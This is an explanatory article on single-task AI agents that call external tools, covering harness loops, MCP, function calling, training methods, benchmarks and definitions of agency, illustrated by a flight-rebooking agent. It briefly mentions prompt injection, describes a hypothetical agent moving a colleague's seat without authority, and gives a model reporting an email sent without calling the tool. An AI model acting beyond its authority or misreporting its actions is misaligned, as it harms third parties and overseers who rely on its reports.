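# Single-task AI agents and language models that call external tools

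## What a single-task agent is

A single-task agent is a software system that takes one request, carries it out by calling external tools, returns a result and stops. The tools are ordinary functions, such as a flight search or a command that sends an email. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, chooses which tools to use and in what order. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list typical errands for the company's agent, including booking an appointment at a motor-vehicle office, filling in passport renewal forms and signing up for utilities in a new apartment.

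A single-task agent's work has a natural end, which makes it easier to describe than a standing agent, whose work has none. The "dots" that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 are standing agents. They are always on and keep working between conversations.

### One request from start to finish

For example, an agent with four tools might receive the request "Move my Thursday flight to Friday morning if it costs under $100 extra, and email me the itinerary."

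| Tool | What it does | Effect outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| get_booking | Fetches the traveller's reservation from the airline | None: it only reads |
| search_flights | Fetches available flights and their prices | None: it only reads |
| change_booking | Moves the reservation to another flight | Alters the airline's records and may charge a card |
| send_email | Sends a message through a mail provider | Puts a message in someone's inbox |

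The request first reaches the harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness gives the model the request and a description of each tool. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names get_booking. The harness checks the call and runs the tool, which queries the airline's reservation system. The airline owns this external service and keeps its records there. The system returns a reservation for Thursday at 6:40 p.m. The harness adds the reservation to the text so far and runs the model again.

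The model now outputs a call to search_flights for the same route on Friday morning. Say the airline's system returns two flights, one at 8:10 for $74 more than the traveller has paid and one at 10:30 for $131 more. Only the 8:10 flight meets the condition, so the model outputs a call to change_booking with that flight. The airline moves the traveller, charges $74 and returns a confirmation. The model then outputs a call to send_email with the new itinerary as the body of the message. Its last output contains no tool call, only a short message telling the traveller that the flight now leaves on Friday at 8:10, the change cost $74, and the itinerary is in their inbox. The harness displays this message and stops.

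A run is everything from the arrival of the request to that stop. Its result is the report to the traveller and the changes in external services, which here are a new reservation, a card charge and an email. If both Friday flights had cost more than $100, a correct result would have included no change to the reservation.

The most important difference among the tools is whether they only read information or also change something. If the harness runs search_flights twice by mistake, the airline's records stay the same, but if it runs send_email twice, the traveller gets two emails, and a mistaken change_booking can cost money. When OpenAI first gave ChatGPT a web browser in March 2023, it limited the browser to requests that fetch pages, which ruled out submitting forms and other transactions. OpenAI rightly claimed only that this reduced certain risks. Reading can still be dangerous because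 a fetched page can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user, a problem known as prompt injection.

### Why the model cannot do this alone

A language model takes in text and produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) states that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". For the flight request, this means the model cannot look up the reservation or Friday's fares, because a private booking made last week is not in its training data, and neither are the fares. It also cannot change the reservation, even if it produces the sentence "I have moved your flight to Friday".

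A tool call has the same limitation, since it is also only text until the harness acts on it. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* illustrates this with a small harness around Mistral Small, a model that can run on a personal computer, and a tool called read_temperature. The model produced a call to the tool, the harness ran it and returned the number 25, and the model reported a room temperature of 25°C. The tool used no thermometer and always returned 25, but nothing in the text that reached the model could have revealed this. Similarly, if get_booking returned an invented reservation, the flight agent's report would read just as smoothly.

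The model also keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the harness has to resend the request and all the earlier tool calls and results every time it runs the model. Otherwise the model would receive a result such as "25" with no indication of what it measured.

Another of the author's trials shows that the model's report can differ from what the harness did. He added a second tool, turn_on_heat, which at first returned an empty reply. The harness ran the tool, but the model then generated a message that it could not control the heating, followed by advice on using a thermostat. When he changed the tool to return "The heat is now on", the model's report matched what the harness had done. He attributed much of this trouble to the model's small size and reasonably expected a stronger one to do better. But a stronger model would still be summarizing whatever text the harness supplied, so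 the airline's records are the place to confirm whether the flight has moved.

### From software agents to a shared protocol

The idea of giving a program an errand is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and her group at MIT built software agents that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by watching their users. At the University of Washington, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld built a "softbot" that accepted a goal and worked out which commands and internet services would achieve it. The softbot was broadly similar to the flight agent but needed more preparation. Programmers had to write a formal description of every command it could use, and users stated their goals through a structured form. A present-day agent can use a tool whose purpose is described in a few lines of ordinary prose, and the request can be a sentence the traveller would have sent to a human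 assistant.

Researchers had connected language models to search engines and other tools before 2023. OpenAI cited several of these systems, including its own WebGPT, when it announced ChatGPT plug-ins on 23 March 2023. A plug-in is an external service packaged so that a host model can call it. The developer supplied a web interface to the service and a file describing it. When a user turned on the plug-in, ChatGPT added the description to the model's input, and the model could then call the service. The first twelve outside partners included the travel companies Expedia and KAYAK, and OpenAI listed booking flights as a likely use. OpenAI first admitted users from a waiting list, then began a wider test for paying subscribers on 12 May.

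Plug-ins in this form lasted about a year. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that links to the company's help notice, users could not start new plug-in conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April. KnowTechie quoted OpenAI's explanation that users and builders had taken up GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT introduced in November 2023. Low demand may also have been a reason. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier said plug-ins lacked "product market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them, in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down.

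On 13 June 2023, less than three months after the plug-in launch, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a less visible feature that outlasted plug-ins. Function calling gave outside programmers a direct way to connect OpenAI's models to tools. A programmer could describe functions to the model, and OpenAI had trained two of its models to detect when a request needed one of those functions and to produce the arguments in a fixed format. One of OpenAI's examples was a send_email function much like the flight agent's. The programmer's own code runs the function and passes the result back to the model, as the programmer Willison (2023) explained on the day of release. Any programmer could therefore write a harness and choose which tools to put in it, whereas the harness for plug-ins had been part of ChatGPT.

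Developers still had to repeat a lot of work. A tool written for one AI product did not automatically work in another, so every pairing of product and service could need its own code. Five products and twenty services might require a hundred integrations. With a common standard, each product and each service would need only one, or twenty-five in all. OpenAI had predicted in the plug-in announcement that open standards would emerge, and was working on an early attempt. The standard that spread was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its competitor Anthropic released on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). MCP is an open standard for connecting AI products to outside data and services. An organisation puts its service behind an "MCP server", and any product that follows the protocol can connect to it. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google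 Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

A year later, Anthropic transferred ownership of the protocol to a new fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and other shared software (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 9 December 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together. The project's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction, so the transfer initially changed the protocol's ownership more than the protocol itself. But for a company deciding whether to build on MCP, it helps that no single AI developer owns it.

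OpenAI has returned to the word "plugin", but now uses it for a different product. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 17 December 2025 that OpenAI had opened a directory of "apps" for ChatGPT to outside developers. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI replaced that directory with a Plugin Directory. In September 2026 it said it planned to retire custom GPTs, which had displaced the original plug-ins, and to offer their owners a way to migrate to plugins. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Plugins*, describes the new plugins as packages that can combine MCP servers with reusable instructions and visual interfaces. Other companies call much the same thing a connector.

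### How widely people use these tools

The most frequently cited measure of MCP adoption is monthly downloads of the code libraries for building on it. Anthropic reported more than 97 million in December 2025, along with over 10,000 active public MCP servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion in its release notice for the protocol's July 2026 version.

These counts come from MCP's promoters. Anthropic's download figure covered the Python and TypeScript libraries, while the later one covers the project's four main libraries, so some of the apparent fivefold growth may come from the wider count. Downloads are also a loose guide to use, because an automated system may download the same library many times a day as it rebuilds a program, and a single installed copy may handle millions of tool calls. The figures are good evidence that many programmers are building with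 MCP, but they don't show how many runs take place or how many succeed.

Honeycomb, a company whose software monitors other software, has a figure closer to actual use. Its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, said in an endorsement printed with the July release that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries the company receives each month. Honeycomb's customers are mostly engineers, who probably use agents more than most people do.

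### Ability, consistency and entitlement

The simplest thing to find out about an agent is whether it can complete a task, such as changing a flight booking. A tester gives it the request, waits for the run to end and checks the airline's records. One success shows that the agent can do the task.

One successful run does not show that an agent will succeed again, because language models usually produce somewhat different output each time, even from identical input. One request in the Educated Guesswork trials was for "the current temperature", with no room named. In some runs the model filled in "living room", and in others it produced a question about which room was meant. If a traveller had two Thursday flights, a flight agent that varied in this way might pick the right reservation on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. Measuring how often this happens requires repeated runs of the same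 task.

Repeating the run does not show whether the agent was entitled to do what it did. Suppose the Thursday reservation also covers a colleague, and change_booking moves everyone on it. The traveller ends up on the 8:10 on Friday for $74 and has the itinerary. A test that checked for those things would record a success, on every run if the agent was consistent. But the colleague, who had a meeting on Friday morning and had not agreed to the change, has also lost a seat on Thursday's flight. The airline's system accepted the change because the login permitted it, and its records look normal. To find the fault, someone has to compare those records with what the traveller asked for and had the authority to ask for, and a more capable model does not by itself supply that authority.

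## How a request is turned into tool calls and a result

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) reduce such an agent to a language model plus a harness. The harness checks the form of a call, not whether the traveller has the right to make it, so it would have handled the call that moved the colleague's seat like any other.

### One tool call, step by step

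Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, define a tool by its name, its documentation, its parameters and the function that does the work. The harness keeps the function to itself. It places the name, documentation and parameters in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it runs. For search_flights, that text might look like this:

```json
{"name": "search_flights",
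 "description": "List flights on a route and date, with total fares",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
     "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Airport code"},
     "date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
     "before": {"type": "string", "description": "Latest departure, HH:MM"}},
   "required": ["from", "to", "date"]}}
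```

The format is JSON, a common way of writing labelled values as text. The "parameters" field holds the argument schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes, their types and which of them a call must include. Each family of models has its own markup for tool descriptions. Educated Guesswork printed the text that reached two models. One received the descriptions as JSON between special markers, and the other received something closer to function declarations in a programming language. Software between the harness and the model converts the descriptions into the model's markup, so most programmers never deal with it.

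The model has already called get_booking, and the reply gave a flight from Boston to Chicago on Thursday 15 October at a fare of $212. It now outputs a second call:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"from": "BOS", "to": "ORD",
               "date": "2026-10-16", "before": "12:00"}}
```

None of these values appears in the traveller's request. The airports come from the reservation, the date is the day after the Thursday flight, and noon is a reasonable reading of "morning".

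Before running a tool, the harness should validate the call by parsing the text as JSON, looking up the name in its list of tools and comparing the arguments with the schema. The small harness in Educated Guesswork checked only the name. Its turn_on_heat tool listed a room as a required argument, but in one trial the model called the tool with no arguments and the harness ran it anyway.

If the flight call passes, the harness queries the airline and receives a reply:

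```json
{"id": "call_2", "result": [
  {"offer": "F81", "departs": "08:10", "fare_usd": 286},
  {"offer": "F95", "departs": "10:30", "fare_usd": 343}]}
```

The harness appends the reply to the context, where the shared "id" links it to the call, and runs the model again. In the notation of Hallinan and colleagues, the model samples its first output from P(s | q, T), where q is the request and T is the set of tool descriptions. After a call c returns a result r, the same model, now given a longer context, samples its next output from P(s′ | q, T, c, r).

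The fares in this reply are totals, so the model has to subtract the $212 already paid to get the differences of $74 and $131.

### The loop and its exits

A complete harness repeats these steps in a loop, which in pseudocode looks roughly like this:

```
context = tool descriptions + request
repeat:
    if steps, time or money have reached their limit:
        stop ("budget exhausted")
    output = run the model on context
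    append output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop ("final answer", "question to user" or "refusal")
    for each call in output:
        if the call fails validation:
            reply = description of the fault
        else:
            reply = run the tool
            if the harness cannot continue after this reply:
                stop ("error")
        append reply to context
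```

A final answer, a question and a refusal all end the run in the same way, because each is text with no tool call. The Educated Guesswork loop could end normally only this way, and it printed whatever text the model had produced. That works when a person is reading. If another program sent the request, it might record "I can't help with that" as a completed job, so a harness for unattended use needs the model to label its last output or end the run by calling a special tool. A question usually ends the run, and the traveller's answer starts a new one, though some systems can pause a call while they wait for the user.

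A run can continue after an error. If the model omits the date, the harness can append a message that the date is missing, and the model often corrects the call on the next pass. Changing the call won't fix an expired airline login. If no reply arrives after a change_booking call, retrying is risky because it might change the booking twice.

The budget is there because a model can get stuck. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that the model in *ReAct*, an early design for this kind of loop, frequently repeated its previous steps and failed to get out of the cycle. They capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. The caps did little harm, because runs that needed all seven or all five steps made up only 0.84% and 1.33% of those with correct answers. A cap can do more harm when an agent changes things outside itself. If the flight agent's budget runs out between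 change_booking and send_email, the traveller has a new flight and no message about it. The harness should therefore report that it stopped and which calls it had already run.

### The flight request at $74 and at $120

With the 8:10 flight available for $74 extra, the flight agent goes through the loop five times:

| Pass | Model's output | What the harness appends or does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to get_booking | Thursday 15 October, 6:40 p.m., fare $212 |
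| 2 | Call to search_flights | Two Friday flights, at $286 and $343 |
| 3 | Call to change_booking with offer F81 | Confirmation and a $74 charge |
| 4 | Call to send_email with the new itinerary | Confirmation that the provider accepted the message |
| 5 | Report to the traveller, with no tool call | Displays the report and stops |

Now suppose that Friday morning has only one flight and its fare is $332, or $120 more than the traveller paid. The first two passes go as before. On the third, the model should not output a call to change_booking. But if it does, the call will pass validation, because the tool exists and the offer number is a string, as required. Validation does not check the $100 limit, which appears only in the text of the request. To enforce the limit more reliably, a programmer could have the harness compare the two fares and block the change if the difference is more than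 $100.

The second half of the request is now unclear. The traveller asked for "the itinerary", presumably meaning the new one, but none exists. The agent could email the Thursday itinerary, send nothing, or ask whether $120 would be acceptable. The best result is probably a short report that the cheapest Friday morning flight costs $120 extra and the booking is unchanged. The traveller can then decide, and nobody has to undo anything. This run takes three passes and makes two read-only calls.

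### The same call over MCP

So far, the harness has had its own code for querying the airline. If the airline runs an MCP server, the harness instead asks the server for a list of its tools and receives descriptions much like the one above. It passes them to the model in the usual way. When the model outputs a call, the harness translates it into an MCP request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
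 "params": {
   "name": "search_flights",
   "arguments": {"from": "BOS", "to": "ORD", "date": "2026-10-16"},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
             {"name": "flight-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

MCP standardises the format of the tool list, the call and the reply. It does not determine what search_flights does, which model chooses it or when the loop stops. As Educated Guesswork points out, the model needs no information about MCP, because the harness does all the translation. A new version of MCP therefore requires changes to harnesses and servers but no retraining of models.

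The version dated 28 July 2026 made such changes necessary. Under earlier versions, a client and server began with a handshake, and the client then attached a session identifier to its later requests. If a large service ran on many machines, either each request had to reach the machine that held its session, or all the machines had to share storage. The new version removes the handshake and the sessions. Every request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the features the client supports, so any machine can answer it. The method and the tool's name are also in the headers, the short labels in front of a web request, so a gateway can route or block a call to change_booking without reading its contents.

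When a server still has to connect one call with another, it can return an explicit handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The offer number F81 would be a handle if the airline were holding the $286 fare under it. According to the Model Context Protocol release notice, handles work better than hidden session state because the model has the handle in its context and can pass it from one tool to another, but the notice gives no measurements. Handles also make a new kind of error possible, since a model that copied F95 instead of F81 would produce a valid call for the wrong flight.

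The same release let servers request a missing detail from the user and moved long-running calls into an extension named Tasks.

### How models learned to call tools

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with one to six worked examples instead of training it. The examples alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that affects nothing outside the model, such as a note about what to look up next. An action is a command to a tool, and an observation is the tool's reply. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had commands to search for a page, find a phrase on it and finish with an answer.

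The benefit was modest on these questions. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on at least two Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone and 29.4% with reasoning alone and no tools. Tools helped more on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, where the model scored 60.9% with thoughts and actions, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. The largest gains came in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, where ReAct's success rate exceeded that of earlier trained systems by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

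*ReAct* attributed these gains to the interleaving of thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that explanation. In its experiments, what mattered was how closely the worked examples resembled the test task, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a good reason to doubt that a few examples taught the model to plan. It is not a reason to abandon the loop, which a harness needs however the model came by its abilities. A smaller experiment by Yao and colleagues was closer to later practice. They trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a 62-billion-parameter model that had only worked examples to go on. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

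Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training data. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of calls to each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. The model then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran every call and kept it only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L is the model's prediction loss on the text after the call, meaning how improbable the model found the words that actually came next. For a call at position i,

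L(z) = −Σ w(j−i) · log p(x_j | z, x_1 … x_(j−1)), summed over j from i to the end of the text.

Here x_j is the j-th token, or piece of a word, p is the probability the model assigned to it, and z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text. The weights w fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help the model predict the words right after it. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how large the improvement must be.

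One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The calculator returns 0.29 for 400 divided by 1400, which makes "29%" much easier to predict. L⁻ includes a call without its result, so a call cannot qualify just because its wording hints at the answer. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

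Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls left in. On three sets of incomplete factual statements that it had to finish, the trained model scored 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

The method suits tools that look things up. A call to change_booking would rarely help to predict the next words of a web page, and checking whether it did would require thousands of unwanted trial bookings. Toolformer also allowed only one call per input during testing, to prevent endless calls, so it could not have completed the flight request.

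Developers now usually train tool use in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct calls from a large set of examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks with working tools, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. Developers of the largest commercial models publish few details of either stage, so more is known about how small open models are trained.

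Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, fine-tuned a model of 270 million parameters on about 41,000 Arabic requests. Each training example contained tool descriptions, the day's date, a request and the correct call. Training minimised −log P(y | x), where y is the call and x is everything before it, so the model learned to produce calls rather than imitate the requests. They first listed all 36 tools in every example, which made the examples so long that the software cut off the end, where the correct call was. They later listed five tools per example, the correct one and four chosen at random, or five random ones when the request needed no tool.

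Fine-tuning reduced the share of outputs that software could not parse as tool calls from 87% to under 1%. The initial rate was unusually high because the base model handled Arabic poorly and its developers had intended it for further training. Most of the remaining errors were well-formed calls with the wrong meaning. Evidently, it is much easier to teach a model, at least one this small, to format a call correctly than to choose the right one.

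### Errors within a call

A call can go wrong in six main ways, and validation against the schema catches only two of them.

| Error | Example in the flight request | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | change_booking before any search for fares | No |
| Invented tool | rebook_flight, which is not on the list | Yes |
| Malformed arguments | A search with no date | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong arguments | A search for Saturday 17 October | No |
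| Needless call | A second, identical email | No |
| Missing call | A report that the email has gone, with no call to send_email | No |

In one Educated Guesswork trial, the author asked the model to turn on the heat if the room was under 40°C, without mentioning that a tool could do this. The model called read_temperature, received 25 and then gave advice about thermostats instead of calling the tool to turn on the heat. A harness cannot catch this error by validating calls, because there is no call to check.

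Plausible but wrong arguments are probably the most troublesome, because the external service accepts them too. *RGFC* (2026) proposes checking first that the tool's name is on the list, then that the required arguments are present, and finally that each value has a basis in the user's request. The last check can catch an invented room name, but it would be too strict for the flight agent, because the user's request contains neither "2026-10-16" nor "F81". The harness would also have to trace values to earlier tool replies, and it would still need a way to confirm that the day after Thursday 15 October is the 16th.

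The error may also come from the tool's description. Hallinan and colleagues call a tool "opaque" when its documentation is missing or wrong, or when its behaviour is too complicated to document fully. They note that descriptions of MCP tools vary widely in quality. If the description of search_flights did not specify that prices are total fares, a model could reasonably take $286 to be the extra cost and leave the booking alone. The call and the airline's reply would both be correct, but the traveller would miss a $74 change that met the condition. Hallinan and colleagues had a second model study what happened when an agent used the tools and then rewrite their descriptions. Their method scored 18.6% higher on average than existing ways of improving descriptions. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, it is probably worth rereading the tool's description before replacing the model.

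### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks calls

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard that most published comparisons of tool calling rely on. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation of the test, reproduces a question in which a user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function named calc_binomial_probability, and the correct call passes it n=20, k=5 and p=0.6.

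The leaderboard's main check parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the structure of code, with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. It then compares this tree with the tree of a reference call. Differences in spacing do not matter, but a call with the values of n and k swapped fails, even though both are whole numbers and would pass a schema check. The check does not run the function, so it can easily cover thousands of functions. It also gives the same result every time, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used.

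Other parts of the leaderboard test for other errors. Some questions require several calls at once or a choice among similar functions. Others offer only irrelevant functions, so the model should call none, and some leave out a function or detail that the task requires. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, a guide to running version 3, the test executes the call for some questions. In multi-turn conversations, it also checks the state after the calls.

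Comparison with a reference call works best when a question has one right answer, such as 20 for the number of rolls. An email to the traveller, however, could be worded in many acceptable ways. *PluginEval* (2026) therefore uses a language model to compare the meaning of each argument with that of a human-verified reference call. *CONFETTI* (2025) keeps the tree but scores text arguments by their similarity to the reference. Both approaches tolerate harmless differences in wording, but both rely on another model's judgement.

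The reference calls can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) used CONFETTI's 506 conversation entries to compare models and found that some reference calls named the wrong function or contained values that did not fit the conversation. Its researchers had GPT-5 flag suspicious entries and a person review each proposed correction. Small differences between two models' scores on such a test may reflect errors in the reference calls more than differences in the models' ability.

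In mid-2025, several generations of models ago, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks. The distinction between single-turn calls and longer tasks still matters when reading a score, because changing a flight takes four correct calls in a row.

### What one wrong call does to the next

In an August 2026 preprint, *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues measured how much early errors damage later calls. They built chains of up to eight calls in which each tool returned a number. The model had to pass that number to one tool if it was even and to another if it was odd. Each tool computed its output from constants that the model never received, so the model could get the right number only by making the right call.

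The researchers tested every step under two conditions. In one, the context contained a correct history, whatever the model had done before. In the other, it contained the model's own earlier calls, including any mistakes. If p is the model's accuracy with a correct history and g its accuracy with its own, the loss from earlier mistakes is L = 1 − g/p. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the results were:

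| Calls in the chain | Accuracy with a correct history (p) | Accuracy with its own history (g) | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

Accuracy fell somewhat as the chain of calls grew, even when the history was correct, but the model's own mistakes lowered it far more. A second small model, ALLaM 2 7B, lost 68.4% in accuracy at six calls.

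The paper's headline figure, a loss of roughly 70%, comes from these two models alone. Three larger models made few errors or none. Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 steps, and gpt-oss-120b made one fresh error. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% at six calls, but on only 12 tasks, and the 89% interval ran from about 6% to 35%. A sixth model completed no tasks because trial runs had used up its daily allowance. ALLaM is also a doubtful example of an agent whose early errors cause later ones, since its choices tended to go against the even-or-odd rule from the start. The experiment shows that errors can spread quickly in weak models, but it does not give a rate that applies to current leading ones.

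The more widely useful finding is that the scoring could not distinguish a model that detected its errors from one that never did. After a first mistake, none of the 869 later steps matched the reference answer. This was close to inevitable, because a model on the wrong path could not compute the number that the correct path would have produced.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored their saved data, counting a call as correct if it correctly used the number the model had, even if that number was wrong. By this measure, an earlier error reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 15% and ALLaM's by about 32%, with wide intervals around both figures. Most of the apparent collapse in accuracy therefore came from calls that correctly used a wrong number.

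All 389 errors that the models made with a correct history were wrong choices of tool. The researchers do not conclude from this that arguments are easy to get right, since the models had to copy a number from the previous reply, which is about as simple as an argument can be. They also leave open whether their result about scoring extends to more realistic tasks.

The flight request suggests one reason it might not extend fully. If the agent searches Saturday by mistake and the airline's reply includes the date, the model can notice the error and search again. A test that requires one exact sequence of calls would count the extra search as a fault, even though checking the reservation afterwards would show the traveller booked on the 8:10 on Friday.

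## Stand-alone agents and language models with plug-ins: what separates them

Suppose the traveller asks a chat model whether Thursday's 6:40 p.m. flight to Chicago is on time. The model makes one call to a flight-status plug-in and reports the 25-minute delay it returns. The traveller then decides what to do. With the rebooking request, the traveller delegates the whole task to the flight agent and sees no output until the agent has finished.

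A stand-alone agent is a complete system that may have several plug-ins among its tools, and each plug-in is only a component. The flight agent and the chat model could run on the same language model and use the same flight-status plug-in, though most people would call only the first an agent. The two differ in how their parts are arranged, which five tests help to describe.

| Test | Chat model with a flight-status plug-in | Agent with the rebooking request |
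|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | The traveller, after each answer | The model, until the run ends |
| Does the system receive the outcome and act again? | It receives one reply and puts it into words | Yes, after every call, so the fares determine whether it books |
| Who holds the credentials? | The plug-in's operator, who needs no access to the traveller's accounts | The harness or a connected service, with logins for the booking and the mailbox |
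| Where can the user intervene? | Between any two messages | Only where the run pauses or offers a way to stop it |
| What persists afterwards? | A conversation | A new reservation, a card charge and an email |

A system with more agency need not have more access to private data or make more lasting changes. A chat model connected to a private mailbox can read years of correspondence with one call, while an agent that makes a hundred searches of public web pages may need no login. If a plug-in offers change_booking, a single call from a chat model can move a flight as permanently as an agent can. Definitions of agency mostly concern who chooses the next step and whether the system acts on the results. Credentials and lasting effects depend more on how someone has set up the system, and a company can change them without altering the model.

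### Does calling a tool make a model an agent?

One can argue that a chat model that calls a tool is an agent, just as the flight agent is. On this argument, an agent is anything that acts on its environment, and calling a tool is a way of acting on the environment.

The opening premise resembles Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which counts as an agent anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that this definition depends on what counts as sensing and acting. If receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent.

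The usual test case is a thermostat, which acts on its environment by measuring a room's temperature and switching the heating on or off. Franklin and Graesser accepted it as an agent even under their own stricter definition, though at the bottom of the range. That choice is coherent, but if "agent" covers a thermostat, a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing about what a chat model can do from hearing it called an agent.

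The thermostat's switch changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. The chat model's call has no effect on the delay, and the model stops calling tools after one reply. If the definition also required this kind of feedback, it would still include the thermostat but might exclude the chat model.

The premise that a tool call acts on the environment is true of some calls and false of others, depending on which environment matters. Franklin and Graesser held that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment. A call to change_booking changes the airline's records, while a flight-status query only reads them. The query may add a line to a server's log, but if that counted as acting on the airline, so would loading a timetable in a browser. The query does affect the conversation, because it changes the text in the model's context and therefore what the model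 produces next.

Even if both premises are true, it does not follow from "the call acts" that "the model acts", because the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) executes the call and may block it.

It makes more sense to apply "agent" to the whole system than to the model, because the model selects the actions and the harness and tools carry them out. Even then, one tool call is not enough to make the system an agent. The model is still more than a passive component. When a harness runs every valid call without further checks, the model's output alone determines whether the traveller flies at 8:10 or 10:30. One could compare the model to a manager who orders a purchase, and who has made that purchase even if a clerk fills in the form.

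### Four ways to define an agent

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in a way that affects what it will sense later. The agenda may come from a designer rather than from the program itself.

Their standard example of a program that is not an agent is a payroll program. It takes input and produces output, but its output does not normally affect its later input. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Similarly, they said that a spell checker that checks a document on demand is typically not an agent, but one that corrects errors as a person types might be.

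The flight agent meets the feedback requirement because, after it changes the reservation, a second call to get_booking would return the Friday flight. The requirement to act over time is harder to judge. During a run, the agent takes a series of actions, each of which depends on earlier replies, but between runs it is as inactive as the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser wrote that every agent is a continuously running process, but also that a software agent, once invoked, typically runs until it decides to stop. On the more generous reading, a single-task agent is an agent for as long as its run lasts. They warned that their definition would fail in borderline cases.

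Programmers who build with language models have mostly settled on a simpler definition of an agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. He had earlier collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, which a model sorted into 13 groups. The loop stops when the goal is met, and the goal can come from a person or from another model. The earlier steps in the loop serve as short-term memory, and long-term memory is optional.

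*What is an agent?* adds that the model chooses each step based on the last result. When the model has tools for both reading and changing things, a run naturally becomes a cycle of looking, making a change and looking again. A request that one tool call can satisfy doesn't need this cycle.

This definition is easy to apply, because anyone with the harness's code can check whether it contains a loop. The check has to cover what the system can do, since a record of one run may mislead. If the traveller asks the flight agent only "When do I leave?", it calls get_booking once and answers, exactly as the chat model with a plug-in would. It would be odd to say that the system isn't an agent while it handles that request, though a company that sends it only such requests has little use for the loop.

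OpenAI has favoured defining an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user, according to a press pack that Willison quoted. He found this too vague, and "independently" does leave open how much the system does alone. But "on behalf of" specifies that an agent acts for someone, whereas a loop of tool calls could delete files without acting for anyone. Franklin and Graesser had noted two ordinary senses of "agent", one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. The flight agent fits the second sense because it spends the traveller's money and needs permission to do so.

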